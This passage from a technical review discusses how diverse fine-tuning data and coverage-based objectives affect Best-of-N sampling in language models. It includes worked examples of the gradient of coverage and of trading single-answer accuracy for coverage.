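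Training Olmo 3 7B on the diverse set raised coverage with eight answers by 16.9 points on puzzle types absent from fine-tuning. Across the whole test, the model trained on diverse routes solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. These figures imply totals of about 2,300 and 1,220 questions solved. The results come from single runs, but the advantage also appeared in other models and tasks. When one model wrote every example solution, diverse selection still raised average coverage on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

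The similar set is a deliberately narrow baseline, so these gains overstate what a developer would get by replacing ordinary random selection. Against random selection and several other methods, the relative improvement in average score ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%. The method needs little compute, taking about three hours on ordinary processors to select from 2.1 million solutions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on diverse examples has more to learn from in reinforcement learning, because it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on more of the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse examples had such mixed results on 35 of 64 prompts (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the model trained on similar examples. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance.

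Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write three solutions in one reply. They trained one version on replies with three different approaches and another on replies with one approach in three formats. On OlympiadBench, at least one solution was correct for 69.8% of problems with different approaches and 65.8% with different formats. But the first version's individual solutions were correct 67.6% of the time on average, so when one was wrong, the others were usually wrong too. The model may have steered later solutions towards an answer it had already written.

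### Training for the selected answer

All these methods need a measure of diversity, and most of the measures are unreliable. A developer can avoid choosing one by training for what Best-of-N returns. With a perfect verifier, the quantity to maximise is coverage. If p is the chance that one answer is correct, its gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^N\big] = N(1-p)^{N-1}\,\nabla p.$$

With 16 answers, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 13.8 when p is 1%, 0.56 when p is 20%, and 0.0005 when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. *RSPO* (2025) optimises both this objective and max@k, the highest reward among k answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) also uses max@k. An update that improves the model on a hard problem can make it worse on an easy one, and *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes losses in single-answer accuracy to this.

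As with mixed prompt styles, the objective rewards variety only when the model can't predict which approach a problem needs. Suppose approach A solves 60% of some similar-looking problems and approach B solves the other 40%. Always using A gives the highest single-answer accuracy, 60%. If the model is instead trained for coverage with two answers, it should use A 60% of the time and B the rest, which raises coverage from 60% to 76% but lowers single-answer accuracy to 52%.

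Whether users benefit depends on the selector. In this example, the two answers use different approaches 48% of the time, and when they do, exactly one is correct. The selector has to pick the correct one in more than two thirds of those cases for the returned answer to beat the 60% that A achieves alone.

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) includes the selector in training, so the model learns from the reward of the answer that Best-of-N picks. The best mix then depends on the selector's accuracy. In the example, if the selector picks correctly 80% of the time, the model should use A two thirds of the time, and the returned answer is right 67% of the time. If the selector picks correctly only 60% of the time, the model should always use A. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes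 this method from distilling Best-of-N, which trains a model to give the selected answer in one attempt. A model trained through the selector still needs Best-of-N when it answers users.

Chow and colleagues report that their method improved Best-of-N performance and that the model learned to mix its best answers with more diverse ones. This is the most direct evidence that such training can lead to better selected answers. DQO's best-of-ten scores on Dolly also suggest this, but without an independent check of quality. The mathematics experiments with rare-answer bonuses, DIVER and diverse fine-tuning examples measured coverage, so a developer would still have to test whether a real selector could pick out the additional correct answers.
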